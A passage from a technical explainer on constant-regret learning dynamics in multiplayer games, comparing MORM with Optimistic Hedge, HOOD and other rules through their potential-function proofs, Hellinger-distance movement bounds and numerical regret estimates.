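Each step can split one uncovered term into as many as 3m²/4 new ones, and each further difference introduces another factor of order m. To offset both, η has to be of order 1/m³.

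Lifting adds a complication when the mass λ is small. The regret bound then credits the player with less for a given movement, so the squared movement can be larger by a factor of 1/λ. Abbadi and colleagues design the penalty so that the player's response to its regrets shrinks like √λ at the same time. When a player appears twice in a chain, the two effects multiply to

(η²λ) × (η/λ) = η³,

and the mass cancels. The strategy itself is still Hedge's, with a learning rate of η√λ/(1 + √λ) and the prediction added to the total regrets.

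For losses between 0 and 1, each player's regret is at most

22.5 (m + 1)³ (16 + 4 ln N + ln² N),

half the published bound, which is for payoffs between −1 and 1. With three players and ten actions, this is about 44,000. It is far below the previous bound, but still too large to say much about a game of 10,000 rounds.

### A prediction that multiplies

High-order predictions turn out to be unnecessary. Multiplicatively Optimistic Regret Matching, or MORM, predicts only that the last regret vector will repeat. Soleymani and Piliouras start from regret matching, an older rule that plays each action in proportion to its total regret, if positive. MORM changes the weights and multiplies them by the prediction. With R_{t−1}(i) as the total regret against action i so far and c = 2 + ln N,

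x_t(i) ∝ w(η R_{t−1}(i)) · (1 + 4η r_{t−1}(i)),

w(z) = (1 − z/c)^(−c) for z ≤ 0, and w(z) = (1 + z/c)^(c−2) for z ≥ 0.

Optimistic Hedge has the same structure, with both factors exponential. MORM's second factor is a linear version of Optimistic Hedge's prediction, with a coefficient four times as large.

The proof uses a potential Ψ, a single number calculated from all the total regrets multiplied by η. It starts below 3c and is always at least c + ηR_T, so keeping it below 4c limits the regret to 3c/η. Let g_t(i) be the slope of the potential for action i, which is proportional to w. In one round, Ψ rises by at most

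η Σ_i g_t(i) r_t(i) + (2η²/3) Σ_i g_t(i) r_t(i)².

The second sum is the second-order term. Classical regret matching makes its first-order term exactly zero, so the squares add up and the regret bound is √(NT). MORM makes the first-order term negative when the prediction is good. Since the average of r_t under x_t is zero, the update formula gives

Σ_i g_t(i) r_t(i) = −4η Σ_i g_t(i) r_{t−1}(i) r_t(i).

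If the regret vector repeats exactly, the first-order term is −4η² Σ_i g_t(i) r_t(i)², six times as large as the second-order term. In general, the rise in Ψ is at most

2η² Σ_i g_t(i) (r_t(i) − r_{t−1}(i))² − η² Σ_i g_t(i) r_t(i)².

As with Optimistic Hedge, the regret bound increases with changes since the last round and has a negative term that grows with the size of the current values. This negative term uses the same weights that determine the strategy, so it can offset the regret from changes in the player's strategy.

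MORM doesn't need lifting because its potential is always positive, even when the regret is far below zero. The shape of w also makes a player who is well ahead react more slowly. For negative z, the relative change in w from a small change in z falls as 1/(1 − z/c). In a game with three players and ten actions, a player whose regret against every action is about −2,100 reacts at a tenth of its initial rate. Optimistic Hedge is unaffected by this lead because it depends only on the differences between the actions' losses.

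### Counting small moves by many players

In a game with m players, each player's losses change when the others adjust their strategies. The usual analysis bounds this change by the sum of the changes in the other players' probabilities. The square of this sum of m − 1 terms can be as large as m − 1 times the sum of their squares, and adding the bounds for all m players brings in another factor of m. To keep the total small, the learning rate has to be of order 1/m.

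Soleymani and Piliouras measure movement by squared Hellinger distance instead, apart from a conventional factor of 1/2:

H²(x, x′) = Σ_i (√x(i) − √x′(i))².

When players draw their actions independently, the squared distance between their joint distributions is at most the sum of the players' individual squared distances. An expected loss between 0 and 1 changes by at most the square root of that sum.

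Suppose 100 opponents each move from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.51, 0.49). Adding up the changes of 0.01 gives an upper bound of 1 on the change in a player's loss, which is the loss's whole range. The squared Hellinger distances are about 0.0001 each and sum to about 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.1. The largest possible change is actually about 0.08. A small shift by one opponent is hard to detect among the random choices of the other 99, and the joint effect grows like √m instead of m.

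Hellinger distance gives more weight to changes in the probabilities of rare actions. Raising a probability from 0 to 0.01 contributes 0.01 to the squared distance, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 contributes only about 0.00005. The rule must therefore change small probabilities gradually in relative terms, so w falls like a power of the regret instead of exponentially.

With this measure, combining the inequalities for all players gives

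(1/4 − 50mη²) × (total squared movement) ≤ 3mc + 10mη².

Only one factor of m multiplies η², so η = 1/(32√m) is low enough. The total squared movement of all players is then at most 16mc, however long they play. The cycle behind Optimistic Hedge's three-player barrier could not go on forever under MORM, because it would need unlimited movement. Every player's potential stays below 4c, and hence

R_T ≤ 3c/η = 96√m (2 + ln N).

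### What the bounds mean in practice

For three players with ten actions each, MORM's bound is

96 × 1.732 × 4.303 ≈ 715.

It falls below √(T ln N), the bound for plain Hedge with a decreasing learning rate, after about 222,000 rounds. If the players know T and tune Hedge to it, it falls below Hedge's bound after about 445,000 rounds. HOOD takes about 840 million rounds to fall below √(T ln N), and ECHO-OFTRL takes about 10^91.

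Whether MORM or Hedge needs fewer rounds to guarantee an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium depends on the accuracy required. For an error of 0.01, MORM needs about 72,000 rounds and Hedge with a decreasing learning rate needs 23,000. For an error of 0.001, MORM needs 715,000 and Hedge needs 2.3 million.

MORM's constants are still small for this literature. In the same game, the explicit logarithmic bound that Dagan and colleagues prove for Optimistic Hedge is about 480,000 after a million rounds. But Optimistic Hedge has the better guarantee in two-player zero-sum games. With ten actions, its regret is at most 24.5 per player, compared with 584 for MORM.

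The table leaves out constant factors. The computation it lists is for one player's update, after the player has seen its losses. The "search" is for the mass λ.

| Rule | Regret in self-play | Regret against an adversary | Cost per round | Order of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Hedge | √(T ln N) | √(T ln N) | N | 0 |
| Optimistic Hedge | √m ln N ln T | √(T ln N) with a safeguard | N | 1 |
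| Clairvoyant multiplicative weights | m ln N, selected rounds only | No guarantee | N | Fixed point |
| Lifted rule of Farina and colleagues | mN ln T | √(T ln N) | N ln ln T | 1 |
| Cautious Optimism | m ln² N ln T | √(T ln N) | N ln ln T | 1 |
| ECHO-OFTRL | m^21 ln⁴ N | No guarantee | mN plus a search | m |
| HOOD | m³ ln² N | √(T ln N) after switching rules | mN plus a search | m + 1 |
| MORM | √m ln N | √m ln N + √(T ln N) with a safeguard | N | 1 |

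The guarantees against adversaries differ more than the table shows. A HOOD player follows the rule until its regret exceeds the self-play bound, then switches permanently to a rule designed for adversaries. With three players and ten actions, an adversary could cause a regret of 44,000 before the switch.

A MORM player checks its potential after every round and lowers η only if the potential exceeds 4c. This never happens when everyone follows the rule, so the safeguard doesn't increase regret in self-play. Against an adversary, the regret is at most 96√m (2 + ln N) + 21√(T(2 + ln N)). In the three-player example with 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 5,100, far more than plain Hedge's bound of 107.

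All three constant bounds also require each player to know the number of players and see the exact expected loss of every action. Under bandit feedback, constant regret is impossible in general. Soleymani and Piliouras leave open whether the factor √m is necessary, and note that good lower bounds for general games are largely missing.
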